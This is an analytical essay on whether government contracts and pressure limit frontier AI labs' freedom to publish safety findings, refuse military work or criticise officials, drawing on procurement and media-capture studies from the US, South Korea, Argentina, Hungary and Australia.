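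The public sees more of the British institute's work than of CAISI's. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing worth listing, or it may have privately told the labs about findings that they could not or did not want to publish. The labs wrote the cards, so they also had some control over how AISI's findings appeared.

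The secrecy makes it harder to judge the government's decisions. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that CAISI had done the analysis behind the June export controls, but Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence. If the government published the assessment, people could at least see whether it supported the controls.

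### Refusing military work

Google chose not to renew a defence contract because its employees objected. In 2017 it began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. After the work became public in 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google announced its decision that June. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but allowed other military work.

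Google's refusal angered officials. In 2019 President Trump accused the company of helping China's military instead of America's, though after meeting its chief executive he said it was committed to the US armed forces. But the government did not exclude Google from federal business, and in December 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four companies to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Project Maven continued without Google, and in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball, a former White House adviser, credits the project with reducing missile-targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20. Google's refusal in 2018 therefore lost it little more than the contract, whereas Anthropic's refusal in 2026 led to an attempt to cut it off from the whole government.

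In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition, and that the company would continue to respect international law and human rights. That July Google received one of the four Pentagon agreements, and in December its Gemini model was the first on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform.

A growing military market could explain Google's change to its principles at least as well as fear of Trump does. Other companies had loosened similar rules while Joe Biden was president. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November. Google had also been returning to defence work for years. But it changed its principles about two weeks after Trump returned to office, so the new administration may have affected the timing.

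Of the four labs with those agreements, only Anthropic publicly refused the any-lawful-use clause. Ball cited reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had still kept its contract with Anthropic and respected the company's limits on surveillance and weapons. If those reports are correct, part of the US military accepted the restrictions that Hegseth had rejected, and a lab's freedom to refuse may depend partly on which official it is dealing with.

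### Criticising the government

Some of Anthropic's competitors and investors publicly opposed its exclusion. OpenAI wrote in the post about its own Pentagon agreement that it did not think the government should designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that it had told officials this. Microsoft filed a brief in its own name in the San Francisco case, asking the judge to temporarily block the designation. Google and Amazon were more cautious and mainly assured their cloud customers that they could still use Claude for work unrelated to defence.

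Commercial interests only partly explain which companies criticised Anthropic's exclusion. Microsoft sells Claude to its customers and had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so it had money at stake. Yet Google and Amazon were also large investors and said less, perhaps because they preferred to speak through trade associations. OpenAI stood to gain from the exclusion and still opposed it, although it also had reason to fear that officials might use the same power against it. Microsoft and OpenAI both had substantial government business, so these ties did not prevent all criticism.

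Labs' positions on regulation have changed more. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that regulating AI was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review the safety of their most advanced models. The AI Now Institute sees this as a sign that the industry supported regulation only until power shifted against it. It also criticises Anthropic for first opposing the bill and then giving it hedged support. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain.

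But the dispute over SB 1047 took place in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so fear of his administration is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's change of position. The bill was a state measure, and eight Democratic members of Congress also opposed it. OpenAI may have changed its position because a specific bill threatened its business in a way that a general call for regulation did not.

Political influence is more plausible in March 2025, when the new administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's claim that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. Abiri argues that companies and officials use the race with China to justify weaker safety rules. He illustrates this with quotations but did not systematically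 compare what labs told different governments. OpenAI might have believed its warning all along and emphasised it because it suited the new president, since people usually choose arguments that their audience will like. Anthropic answered the same request by asking for more government testing of models and tighter controls on chip exports.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both criticising the administration, but mostly over restrictions on their own products, which they had a strong commercial reason to oppose. Criticism of policies that don't cost a lab money would be better evidence of independence, but it is harder to find.

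Dean Ball, who had been the main drafter of the AI Action Plan at the White House, gave an interview in June 2026 as he prepared to join OpenAI. He criticised the administration's plan to test new models in secret, warning of a future in which the government makes decisions about AI systems that the public doesn't know exist. He thought this would threaten civil liberties under any president and lead to worse decisions, because a few busy officials with little knowledge of AI would be improvising. He called Anthropic's designation "just totally an own goal" and said he would have resigned over it if he had still been in government.

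The interview's host said OpenAI had not asked to review it, and Ball kept the right to write publicly about AI policy. The company hired a prominent critic of some government decisions while it was negotiating with that government over GPT-5.6. However, Ball gave the interview before he started work, and his team is separate from the one that lobbies for OpenAI. He was also sympathetic to the administration on many other subjects, so officials may have found him easier to tolerate than an outright opponent. His writing after a few years at the company would be better evidence of how much freedom he has.

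### Competition, conviction and internal discipline

Labs might publish, refuse or criticise less for reasons unrelated to government pressure, most obviously competition. If a lab declines a defence contract, a competitor may take it, and a detailed safety report can help other companies copy a method or give customers a reason to leave. Google's executives mentioned global competition when they dropped the weapons pledge. Before the current administration, Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. He concluded that contract law and purchasing procedures were among the biggest obstacles. Most AI firms are much smaller than a frontier lab, but his work suggests that many companies needed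 no political threat to seek military contracts.

Leaders may also have sincerely changed their minds. Someone who opposed military uses of AI in 2018 might have reconsidered after Russia invaded Ukraine, or after Chinese models began to catch up with American ones. Conviction can also lead a lab to resist a government, as Anthropic's leaders said it did in their case. Sincere belief is hard to distinguish from financial motive, because executives rarely admit to adopting an opinion for money. Their stated reasons are more convincing if they appear in private messages from before any contract was on offer than if they first appear in a press release.

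A lab can also silence its own staff for internal reasons. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

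The researchers denied wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, even though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

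On 8 October they published the letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Neither side alleges that the government pressured OpenAI. A company may legitimately punish staff who leak secrets, and without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether these three did. Even if they did, other employees may now share less with outside evaluators. If fewer safety findings then come out of OpenAI, observers could easily mistake an effect of the dismissals for an effect of its government ties.

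### A comparison that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a somewhat different change in what labs publish and say.

| Cause | What a lab would hold back | Which labs would change most | What would reverse the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the government | Findings and opinions that embarrass officials | Those that depend most on officials' decisions | Officials losing their discretion |
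| Competition | Anything that helps competitors or worries customers | Those with the closest competitors | Competitors disclosing the same things |
| Conviction | Views its leaders no longer hold | Those whose leaders changed their minds | New evidence or new leaders |
| Internal discipline | Anything staff would share without approval | Those that tightened their internal rules | Looser internal rules |

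The most useful comparison would track, at the same lab, findings that embarrass officials and findings that embarrass only the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab published eight out of ten findings of each kind before the government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. Afterwards it published four out of ten findings that embarrassed officials and seven out of ten that embarrassed only the company. Competition or stricter internal rules might explain a drop of one in both kinds, but not the further drop of three in findings that embarrassed officials. If a similar lab with little to lose from American officials showed no such gap, fear of the government would be the most likely explanation.

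Nobody outside the labs can make this comparison now, because it requires a list of each lab's unpublished findings. It would also involve only a handful of companies, so one unusual lab could change the result. New disclosure laws may provide part of the list. Another source is Britain's AISI, which tests some of the same models and answers to a different government. If it regularly reported politically awkward dangers that American labs had found but left out of their own system cards, that would suggest self-censorship. But AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so it may avoid embarrassing the labs whose models it wants to test.

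## Statistical studies of political ties and public contracts

Governments buy from thousands of firms, so economists can make comparisons that they could not make with only a handful of AI labs. They look for an event, usually an election, that gave some companies a political tie for reasons unrelated to the companies' quality. Then they compare how those companies' contracts changed with how other companies' contracts changed.

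A correlation between companies' political activity and their government contracts is weak evidence that one causes the other. Hadani, Munshi and Clark (2017), in *The More You Give, the More You Get?*, followed the listed US companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1997 to 2012 and found that those more active in politics also had more valuable government contracts. But a company that already sells a lot to the government has more reason to spend money on politics, and large companies tend to do more of both.

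### Connected directors and chief executives

In the 1994 US elections, the Republicans took control of both the House and the Senate. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) compared listed companies whose directors had ties to the Republicans with those whose directors had ties to the Democrats. After the election, contracts increased substantially for the companies with Republican ties and fell for those with Democratic ties. Few companies can have chosen their directors expecting that result, so the comparison is more convincing than a simple correlation between ties and contracts.

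But a new Congress also changes what the government buys. If the Republicans voted for more weapons, and their former colleagues tended to sit on the boards of arms makers, those companies would have gained without any favours. Goldman and colleagues allowed for differences between industries, which partly addresses this problem. The presidency did not change hands in 1994, so any favours probably came through Congress's influence on agencies and their budgets.

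In South Korea, the president appoints the heads of state-owned firms, which hire private companies to build roads, ports and housing. Schoenherr (2019), in *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions*, studied what happened after Lee Myung Bak won the presidency in December 2007. Lee had graduated from Korea University Business School and had run the builder Hyundai Engineering & Construction. After his election, the number of state firms led by people from these two networks rose from 3 to 12, out of 42. Schoenherr counted 59 private companies, among 630 on the Korean stock market, whose chief executives belonged to the same networks. These companies now had members of their own networks in charge of several large customers.

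Lee's policies might have helped these companies anyway, so Schoenherr compared sales by the same private firm to different state firms. In simplified form, the equation for private firm i and state firm j is

Δy_ij = a_i + b_j + μ · D_ij + e_ij

Here Δy is the change in yearly contracts after the election, a is any change in the private firm's sales to all state firms, b is any change in the state firm's spending on all suppliers, and e is chance. D is 1 if Lee appointed someone from the private firm's network to run the state firm, and 0 otherwise. The effect of the tie is μ. As an invented example, suppose a builder's sales to a newly connected state firm rise from $10 million to $16 million a year, while its sales to an unconnected one rise from $10 million to $12 million. If the two state firms' budgets grew equally, the tie was worth $4 million a year.

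Connected companies' yearly contracts grew more than other companies' did, by an amount equal to about 3 per cent of their assets, and the extra business came from state firms whose new heads belonged to the same network. When the heads of the state firm and the contractor shared a network, construction contracts were about 40 percentage points more likely to run into delays, building mistakes or similar trouble, and about 20 points more likely to rise in price. Contracts that a state firm had signed just before its connected head arrived did not run into more trouble, which suggests that the new heads chose worse builders and did not merely supervise them less. However, those earlier contracts did have more price increases.

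This is favouritism but not clearly patronage, because the favoured executives did not have to support the president. Schoenherr found the same pattern in alumni networks unconnected to Lee. He also found no gain for Korea University graduates from state firms that another graduate already ran before the election. Lee's appointments mattered because they created more of these personal ties. An official who used to work with a lab's executives might likewise favour the lab without expecting praise or silence in return.

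### Contract terms and renegotiation

Politicians can also help a company after it has won a contract. Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2016), in *Political Influence and Government Investment*, examined 931 listed US firms that received $1.0 trillion in federal contracts between 2001 and 2010. They looked at donations to candidates in close elections, where luck helps to decide who wins. They scored each firm by the number of narrow winners it had backed minus the number of narrow losers. Each additional point made a firm about 2 per cent more likely to receive a contract. It also made the firm slightly more likely to win without competition, to get more money or a later deadline after signing, and to face weaker monitoring.

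The effects were larger where politicians had more influence or more freedom. Donations to narrow winners who sat on the main spending committees had 2.9 to 7 times the usual effect. Under the $831 billion stimulus package of 2009, which the government handed out with very little oversight, each point made a firm 3.8 per cent more likely to receive a contract. Firms gained about as much from backing politicians from places where the firms had no operations, so the politicians were not just looking after local employers.

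The published version, *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (2021), examines the resignations and sudden deaths of local politicians, which can end a firm's political tie without warning. It finds that connected firms bid low and later renegotiate the price, deadlines and incentives in their own favour. A low first bid makes the award look fair, as Boston College's *Getting Around the Lowest-Bidder Rule?* (2020) explains.

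A low bid followed by a price increase can also happen without favouritism. De Jaegher, Šoltés and Titl (2023), in *Easing Renegotiation Rules in Public Procurement*, studied a Czech reform that made it easier to change contracts after signing. Winning bids fell because firms expected to recover the difference later, and final prices did not change. Showing favouritism therefore requires showing that connected firms get better changes than unconnected ones, as Brogaard and colleagues tried to do.

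Ferris, Houston and Javakhadze (2019), in *It is a Sweetheart of a Deal*, counted how many of four unusually favourable terms each federal contract contained. Firms that made larger political donations got more of these terms, even after the researchers controlled for lobbying, bargaining power and the hiring of former officials. The researchers also compared donations to winning and losing candidates, because a firm that expects to negotiate a large contract may donate more in advance.

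These findings matter for labs because the Pentagon's 2025 agreements left most of the spending to be decided later. Even if the Pentagon chose all four labs on merit, politics could affect how much each receives.

### Political appointees and official discretion

*Partisan Procurement* (Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis, 2021) compares federal contracts from 2003 to 2015 across US agencies, some of which are more political than others. About 35 per cent of the contracts showed signs of weak competition, such as a closed procedure or a single bid. These signs were most common in executive departments, especially in the offices closest to a department's political leadership.

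Such departments might simply buy things that few companies can make, like warships, but that would not as easily explain two other patterns. Around elections, the executive departments gave out more non-competitive contracts in battleground states, while agencies with more independence did not. And when the White House changed parties, the more political agencies replaced more of their suppliers, while the others did not. A new president could have honest reasons to buy different things from different firms, so the second pattern is suggestive at best. The researchers had no direct evidence of why any official chose any firm. In a summary of the paper, Dahlström and colleagues mention that Rick Bright, a former health official, alleged in May 2020 that his agency had been pressured to give lucrative contracts to politically connected companies.

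The rules for approving contracts without competition may unintentionally give political appointees more influence. At the time of the research, a contracting officer could approve such a contract alone if it was worth up to $650,000. Larger contracts needed approval from a more senior official, and those above $12.5 million went to a higher level, where political appointees are more common. Congress presumably wanted senior people to check large deals, but under these rules a contract the size of the Pentagon's agreements with labs would need approval from the officials with the strongest political motives. Some agencies, including the Pentagon, can also buy prototypes through arrangements exempt from the usual competition law.

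Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2022) studied donations in *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting*. They combined seven warning signs into an index of favouritism risk, then compared contracts that the same agency awarded for the same type of product, in the same state and congressional term. If a firm's donations rose from $10,000 to $5 million, its risk score would rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest change. In the agencies with the least protection from politics, the score would rise by a further third of a standard deviation. Most of the effect came from gifts to the president's party. The researchers counted donations by firms' employees, so their results are relevant to gifts by executives such as OpenAI's Greg Brockman, though his $25 million was far above this range.

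Fazekas and colleagues had no event that made donations random, so firms that donate millions may differ from other firms in ways that their comparisons missed. A high score also shows only that the conditions for favouritism were present. However, they also compared contracts just above and below the values at which a political appointee must be involved. Donors' contracts looked more suspicious, relative to other firms' contracts, when an appointee took part.

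Evidence from Ecuador supports the same explanation. *Political Connections and Misallocation of Procurement Contracts* reports that ties to officials raised a firm's chance of winning a contract most where officials had discretion, and had no sizeable effect where a lottery chose the winner. If connected firms had won only because they knew more about government work or wanted it more, they might have gained under the lottery too, for example by entering more often. Discretion is hard to remove from American government purchasing. *Valuing Ideological Customer Capital Measurement through Procurement* points out that even in open competitions, agencies may not disclose how they weigh factors other than price.

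Of all government purchasing, defence purchasing is the most like that of frontier labs' customers, and two studies report larger differences there. In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan find that during an unexpected surge in US defence spending, firms that lobbied received about a third more in defence contracts than firms that did not. They warn that their data cannot establish cause and effect. An international study, *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, finds that defence contracts are about 40 per cent larger when a company's managers include former military personnel from the buying country. Former officers may get favours from old colleagues or may know what an army needs, and either could help a lab that hires them.

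### Contractors who challenge their customer

A company that thinks an agency has broken the rules on a contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress. It has ten days to file, or five if it wants to stop work on the contract in the meantime. If the protest succeeds, the agency has to reopen the competition and pay the company's costs. Companies filed about 1,680 protests a year between 2005 and 2016.

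Canayaz, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2025), in *Choose Your Battles Wisely*, studied what happens to companies after they win protests. Successful protesters went on to receive more contracts than unsuccessful ones, which seems reassuring, but a well-run company is likely to be good at both protesting and winning contracts. To separate the effect of winning a protest from the effect of being well run, the researchers used power cuts at company head offices. A power cut just before the deadline tends to make a company's protest worse and more likely to fail, but is unrelated to how good the company is at its usual work.

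An example with invented numbers shows how this reveals the effect of winning. Suppose that companies protesting the same contract normally succeed 40 per cent of the time, but 30 per cent of the time after a power cut, and that 50 per cent of the companies without a power cut later get another contract from the agency, compared with 54 per cent of those with one. A power cut is unlikely in itself to make an agency favour a company. If it doesn't, the 4-point gain must come from the 10-point fall in successful protests, so each success reduces the chance of a later contract by 4/10, or 40 percentage points.

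In a 2019 version of the paper, Canayaz and colleagues estimated that a successful protest reduced a company's chance of getting contracts from the same agency by 68 per cent over the next four years, after which the effect faded. Other agencies also gave the company fewer contracts. In an appendix to the published version, Canayaz and colleagues looked only at the year of the protest and estimated a fall of 42 per cent, or 46 per cent for companies among the first to protest a particular contract. Successful protesters also had more of their existing contracts cancelled.

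The researchers favour retaliation as the explanation, and contracting officers have a motive. A 2018 survey by RAND, a research organisation, found that Pentagon staff generally disliked protests and thought companies made weak allegations. Still, the estimates are surprisingly large for a single complaint, and they depend on the power-cut method, since the raw data point the other way. The researchers checked that power cuts just outside the deadline had no such effect on protests, and used satellite images to rule out damage to the companies' premises. However, the method measures the effect only for companies whose protests a power cut could ruin. A large company with lawyers in several cities may be less affected by both the power cut and the officials' resentment.

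A protest over a contract is a legal complaint and usually has little to do with politics, so even proven retaliation would not be patronage as defined here. But a successful protest is the closest case in these studies to a lab publishing an embarrassing finding, because the company has publicly shown that officials made a mistake. The result is also relevant to r, the term in the publication inequality for the share of a loss that courts restore. A successful protester recovers its legal costs and gets a second chance at one contract. If Canayaz and colleagues are right, it then loses other contracts, and nobody will review those losses.

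### Scrutiny that comes with government business

Government contractors may face more scrutiny from the tax authority than other firms do, which is not what one would expect if governments simply rewarded their suppliers with leniency. Gillette, Polk and Stinson, in *Targets of Convenience?*, studied US contractors from 2013 onwards and found more signs of tax authority attention at those with the largest contracts and those that got the largest share of their revenue from the government. They suggest that contractors are convenient to audit because they are easy to find and can't risk a quarrel. Earlier research had found that prominent contractors avoid less tax than other firms do, so the extra attention probably isn't a response to worse behaviour.

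Gillette and colleagues could not observe audits directly, so they relied on what companies wrote about the tax authority in their annual reports and how the companies resolved doubtful tax claims. A contractor worried about audits might write more about them without being audited more often. When the researchers repeated the analysis for other regulators, most of the results went in the opposite direction, so the tax authority may be an exception. If auditors do choose contractors because they are unlikely to fight back, officials would find it easier to pressure a dependent lab for the same reason.

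Pollution offers better evidence that a government customer can improve a supplier's conduct. Among 793 listed US companies between 2001 and 2019, those with 1 per cent more federal contracts released about 0.09 per cent less toxic pollution. Federal rules tell agencies to consider suppliers' environmental records, and companies that had broken environmental law in the previous five years won fewer contracts. When a politician takes over an important congressional committee, companies in that politician's state tend to receive more federal money. After such changes, pollution by those companies fell by about 30 per cent relative to others. The link between contracts and lower pollution was stronger at companies without political connections, which suggests that a well-connected supplier has less to fear from its customer.

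This supports the idea that an agency that depends on a model will demand to know its faults. But the pollution figures are public only because US law has required plants to report toxic releases since 1987, whereas a lab might report a flaw only to the agency.

### How far the results apply to AI labs

Researchers can detect a 2 per cent change in the chance of a contract with data on 931 companies, but not with data on four. Suppose an agency awards contracts to two of four labs, and the winners are the only two whose founders donated to the president's party. Random selection would produce this result one time in six. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements are even less informative, because all four labs got the same maximum value and none of them lost, so there are no winners and losers to compare.

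Labs also grow too fast for a simple before-and-after comparison. Schoenherr's result is believable partly because connected and unconnected Korean companies had increased their government sales at similar rates before the election. A lab's sales can multiply within a year because it has released a better model, and the effect of a political tie formed that year would be nearly impossible to separate from the effect of the model. Some relevant contracts are also missing from the data, since the main federal database leaves out classified ones.

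Frontier labs get most of their money from private customers, which should make them less vulnerable than the companies that protest contracts. Losing several years of business with one agency could ruin a small defence supplier but would hardly affect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Private revenue offers less protection if officials can also interfere with private sales, as Hegseth tried to do with Anthropic, or stop a model's release. Officials have had more freedom over releases than over ordinary contracts, and the studies consistently find larger effects where officials have more freedom. The estimates for contracts may therefore understate the effect of political ties on decisions about releases, although nobody has measured this.

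These studies are fairly strong evidence that political ties can affect who gets public money and on what terms. They are much weaker evidence about lab independence, because they measure what companies received and almost never look at what they said. A firm that renegotiated a contract on generous terms after donating may have stayed just as outspoken, or may have had no opinions about the agency to suppress.

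## Studies of funders' influence on what newspapers and researchers publish

Many newspapers and academic researchers receive government money, and their work is public, so scholars can check whether they publish less about a government's failings when it pays them more. Nobody has done this for AI labs. How well the results apply to labs depends on how badly the newspapers and researchers needed the money, how much they knew that nobody else did, and how many rivals could have published the same news.

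### Government advertising in Argentina

Argentine governments buy a lot of newspaper advertising, from notices of public tenders to praise of their own achievements. Most of it goes through the state news agency, Télam, which reports to the president's office and in practice can place the ads wherever officials like. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) compares this spending with coverage in the country's four main newspapers, Clarín, La Nación, Página 12 and Ámbito Financiero, from April 1998 to December 2007.

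A research assistant measured what share of each newspaper's front page dealt with corruption scandals involving the national government of the day. Each newspaper's monthly score was the sum of its daily shares, so a newspaper that devoted half its front page to scandals on six days would score 3. A transparency group had obtained figures for the government's monthly spending on each newspaper from 2000 onwards. For earlier months, the researchers measured the government's advertisements in each newspaper on two random days a month.

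In simplified form, their main equation for newspaper j in month m under president p is

C_jm = a_jp + b_m + α · G_jm + e_jm

C is the front-page score, G is government advertising in millions of pesos, and e is random variation. The terms a and b are fixed effects. The first removes anything constant about how one paper and one president treat each other. For example, a left-wing paper may attack a right-wing president and get little advertising from him because they dislike each other. The second removes the effect of months in which a big scandal filled every front page. The coefficient α then shows whether a paper printed less about corruption in months when the same president gave it more advertising than usual, relative to the other papers.

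The estimate of α is −0.87. An increase in advertising of one standard deviation, or 0.26 million pesos, was therefore associated with about 0.23 of a front page less corruption coverage per month (0.87 × 0.26). Without the newspaper-president effects, the figure would be about half a page, which suggests that political sympathy explains much of the raw correlation. Also allowing each paper's relationship with each president to drift steadily over time reduces the figure to about 0.14, and the statistical evidence becomes weak. Earlier versions of the study gave larger figures. Di Tella and Franceschelli's working paper reported 0.31 of a page, and Nieman Lab's *How government money can corrupt the press* (2009) gave roughly half a page for an early draft.

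Government advertising had no clear relationship with coverage of scandals in the police, the church or trade unions, as one would expect if the government cared only about its own scandals. But the study cannot prove that advertising money led newspapers to cover corruption less. Officials may prefer not to advertise next to a corruption story, or corruption stories may sell more papers and attract private advertisers, who then take the space. Di Tella told Nieman Lab that it hardly matters whether the money or the coverage changes first, because the press isn't independent in either case. That is true if the government is paying for silence or punishing criticism, but not if private advertisers are outbidding it.

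The papers seem to have shortened stories rather than suppressed them. Advertising had no robust relationship with how many scandals a paper was the first to report, or with how many it had still not reported after a competitor had. Reader demand may explain this. At the two largest papers, an extra front page of corruption coverage was associated with about 1.8 million more copies sold that month, and failing to break a scandal with about 0.8 million fewer. Most scandals took up less than half a front page in total, so a paper usually lost fewer sales by trimming a story than by missing it.

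Frontier labs resemble Clarín and La Nación in their reliance on private revenue. Government advertising made up less than 5 per cent of all advertising in each of those papers in April 2004, compared with 29 per cent at Página 12. The correlation between government advertising and coverage was strongest at Ámbito Financiero, one of the two small papers, but it was also statistically significant at Clarín. Clarín's owner had other reasons to please the government, which extended the company's cable television licences by ten years. A lab waiting for government permission to export or release a model has a similar reason to please the government.

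Private advertising can also depend on a newspaper's or magazine's relationship with the government. In 2005 Argentina's media secretary said that Noticias, a magazine critical of the government, would get no official advertising because of a "political decision". The magazine sued for discrimination. Its editor said that private advertising then fell by half, although circulation was growing. Many large Argentine companies depended on officials for their prices or licences. Legal challenges could also take years. The province of Neuquén withdrew nearly all its advertising from the newspaper Río Negro in December 2002, the month the paper covered a bribery scandal involving the governor. The Supreme Court ruled for the paper almost five years later.

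The main difference between labs and these newspapers is the risk that someone else will publish what they hold back. About half of the 101 scandals in the study appeared in only one paper, so newspapers sometimes had news to themselves, but an editor who held back a scandal still risked a competitor publishing it. A lab that has tested its own unreleased model runs less of that risk and may drop the finding altogether. However, officials have less reason to pay for silence about safety findings, because few of them could bring down a government, as a corruption scandal can.

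### Favours in both directions in Hungary

Szeidl and Szucs criticise the Argentine study for failing to rule out the effect of private advertisers. In their study of Hungary, they compared the advertising of state-owned firms, such as the national lottery, with that of private firms in the same outlets. Both kinds of firm should want to reach customers, so if only the state-owned firms suddenly move their advertising to a government-friendly outlet, they probably have another motive.

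Until 2015 most media connected to the Hungarian right belonged to the business group of Lajos Simicska, a college roommate of Viktor Orbán, the right-wing prime minister. In 2011 the group acquired Metropol, a free tabloid. Within a month, state-owned firms raised Metropol's share of their newspaper advertising from 20 to 50 per cent. Metropol's readership can't have changed that quickly, and private firms did not make a similar shift in their advertising.

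Billboards carry no articles, so they help test whether the government only wanted to support conservative journalism or expected favours in return. Simicska's group bought several billboard companies in 2009. After the right won the 2010 election, state-owned firms raised those companies' share of their billboard advertising from 30 to over 80 per cent, while the companies' share of private firms' billboard advertising stayed below 30 per cent. The companies apparently returned the favour at election time, when the ruling party placed an unusually large share of its campaign posters with them and other parties an unusually small share.

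In February 2015 Simicska and Orbán fell out in public. State-owned firms cut the share of their newspaper advertising that went to Simicska's two dailies from 60 to 20 per cent, while private firms did not change theirs. Simicska's main daily, Magyar Nemzet, had published little about government corruption, but it began to cover the subject about as much as its left-wing competitor did. In 2016 a business group connected to one of Orbán's allies bought Origo, a large news site. State advertising there rose, and its corruption coverage fell relative to that of a similar site.

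The loss of favours may not explain why Magyar Nemzet's coverage changed, since Simicska was now angry with Orbán and might have attacked him anyway. The published version of the study therefore uses a formal model to separate the effect of owners' beliefs from that of advertising. It relies on changes in coverage under the same owner, which constant beliefs cannot explain. If the model's assumptions hold, both beliefs and favours affected coverage. Szeidl and Szucs add that favours can change who owns the media by making outlets more profitable for investors who support the government. An official could similarly gain influence over an AI lab by making it more valuable to friendly investors, without discussing a safety finding with anyone who works there.

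The Hungarian government's spending also raises a problem for Besley and Prat's model, in which silencing only some outlets is pointless. The left-wing daily kept reporting on corruption, yet state-owned firms still paid friendly outlets. Those payments make sense if many people read only one newspaper. Similarly, an official might gain from one lab's silence even while others speak, if that lab's customers or supporters in parliament listen mainly to it. Szeidl and Szucs estimate, however, that each dollar's worth of advertising for a connected outlet cost the Hungarian government about $1.90, partly because advertising placed for political reasons is worth less as advertising.

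Records from Orbán's former office suggest that some outlets favoured by his party, Fidesz, barely needed an audience. The watchdog Átlátszó obtained the records after a long freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to Telex's *Fidesz-friendly media outlets did not necessarily need readers to attract billions* (2026). No frontier lab could survive for long on government favour alone, because it needs private customers and investors to pay for its next model. The Hungarian results are therefore better evidence of how an exchange of favours works than of how likely a lab is to enter one.

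### Surveys of suppressed health research

Researchers who evaluate a health programme for a government are closer to a lab with an unpublished finding, since hardly anyone else knows the result until they publish it. In August 2006 Yazahmeidi and Holman surveyed a random sample of public health academics in Australia about the previous five and a half years. The 302 respondents came from 17 universities (a response rate of 46 per cent). According to *An end to suppressing public health information*, 64 of them (21 per cent) reported having their own research suppressed by governments, in a total of 85 instances.

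Most often, officials blocked publication, delayed it for a long time or asked researchers to "sanitise" a report. They could do this because they had commissioned the work or supplied data with conditions attached, or because government employees belonged to the research team. In 48 per cent of cases, the researchers thought officials had acted because the work drew attention to failings in health services. Another 26 per cent of cases concerned the health of a vulnerable group, such as refugees. Civil Liberties Australia reports that the government agency got its way in 87 per cent of instances. All these figures come from the researchers' accounts, and officials might have described some of the events as ordinary editing or quality control.

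McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, asked about one trial per researcher instead of several years of work. They found 208 published trials of programmes to improve diet, exercise, sexual health or substance use, and got answers from the authors of 104. Of the 98 who answered the relevant questions, 18 reported at least one of seven kinds of pressure:

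- The funder was reluctant to let them publish unfavourable results.
- It delayed publication until a better time, such as after an election.
- It asked them to change their conclusions.
- It asked them to leave out unfavourable findings.
- It discouraged them from presenting results to interested groups.
- It tried to discredit members of the team.
- It demanded changes to the methods that would have produced a more welcome result.

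The first was the most common, at 9 per cent. Some of these are much less serious than suppression, and the survey did not establish whether a reluctant funder had prevented anything.

McCrabb and colleagues calculated that the true share of people who had experienced pressure would be 9 per cent if none of those who did not reply had experienced it, and 59 per cent if all of them had. That range leaves out trials that funders suppressed completely, because the team found its sample through published papers. Anyone surveying labs about their system cards would miss unpublished findings for the same reason.

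Reports of pressure were somewhat more common when the money came from an ordinary government agency, such as a health department or local council (28 per cent), than when it came from a dedicated research agency (19 per cent). This may be because an agency that runs a programme has more to lose from a bad evaluation, but the samples were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. No researcher with only industry or charity funding reported any pressure. This is surprising, and probably reflects the small size of those groups more than companies' respect for independent science.

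Delaying a finding can be enough to keep it out of a decision. McCrabb and colleagues cite an inquiry into missing government research by Sir Stephen Sedley, a former British judge. Sedley found that Parliament had made a critical decision about minimum alcohol prices without important results that the Department of Health had deliberately held back. If an AI lab publishes a model's dangers a month after ministers have approved its use, this may have little more effect than never publishing them.

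A funder may also acquire the power to block publication without wanting to hide anything. *Suppression clauses in university health research* describes an Australian government contract that would have let an agency forbid publication and close the project without explanation. The agency said the clauses came from an old template, and it gave way on them after long negotiations with the researchers. The university would probably have signed the original contract. Once such a clause is in force, a later official can use it for political reasons.

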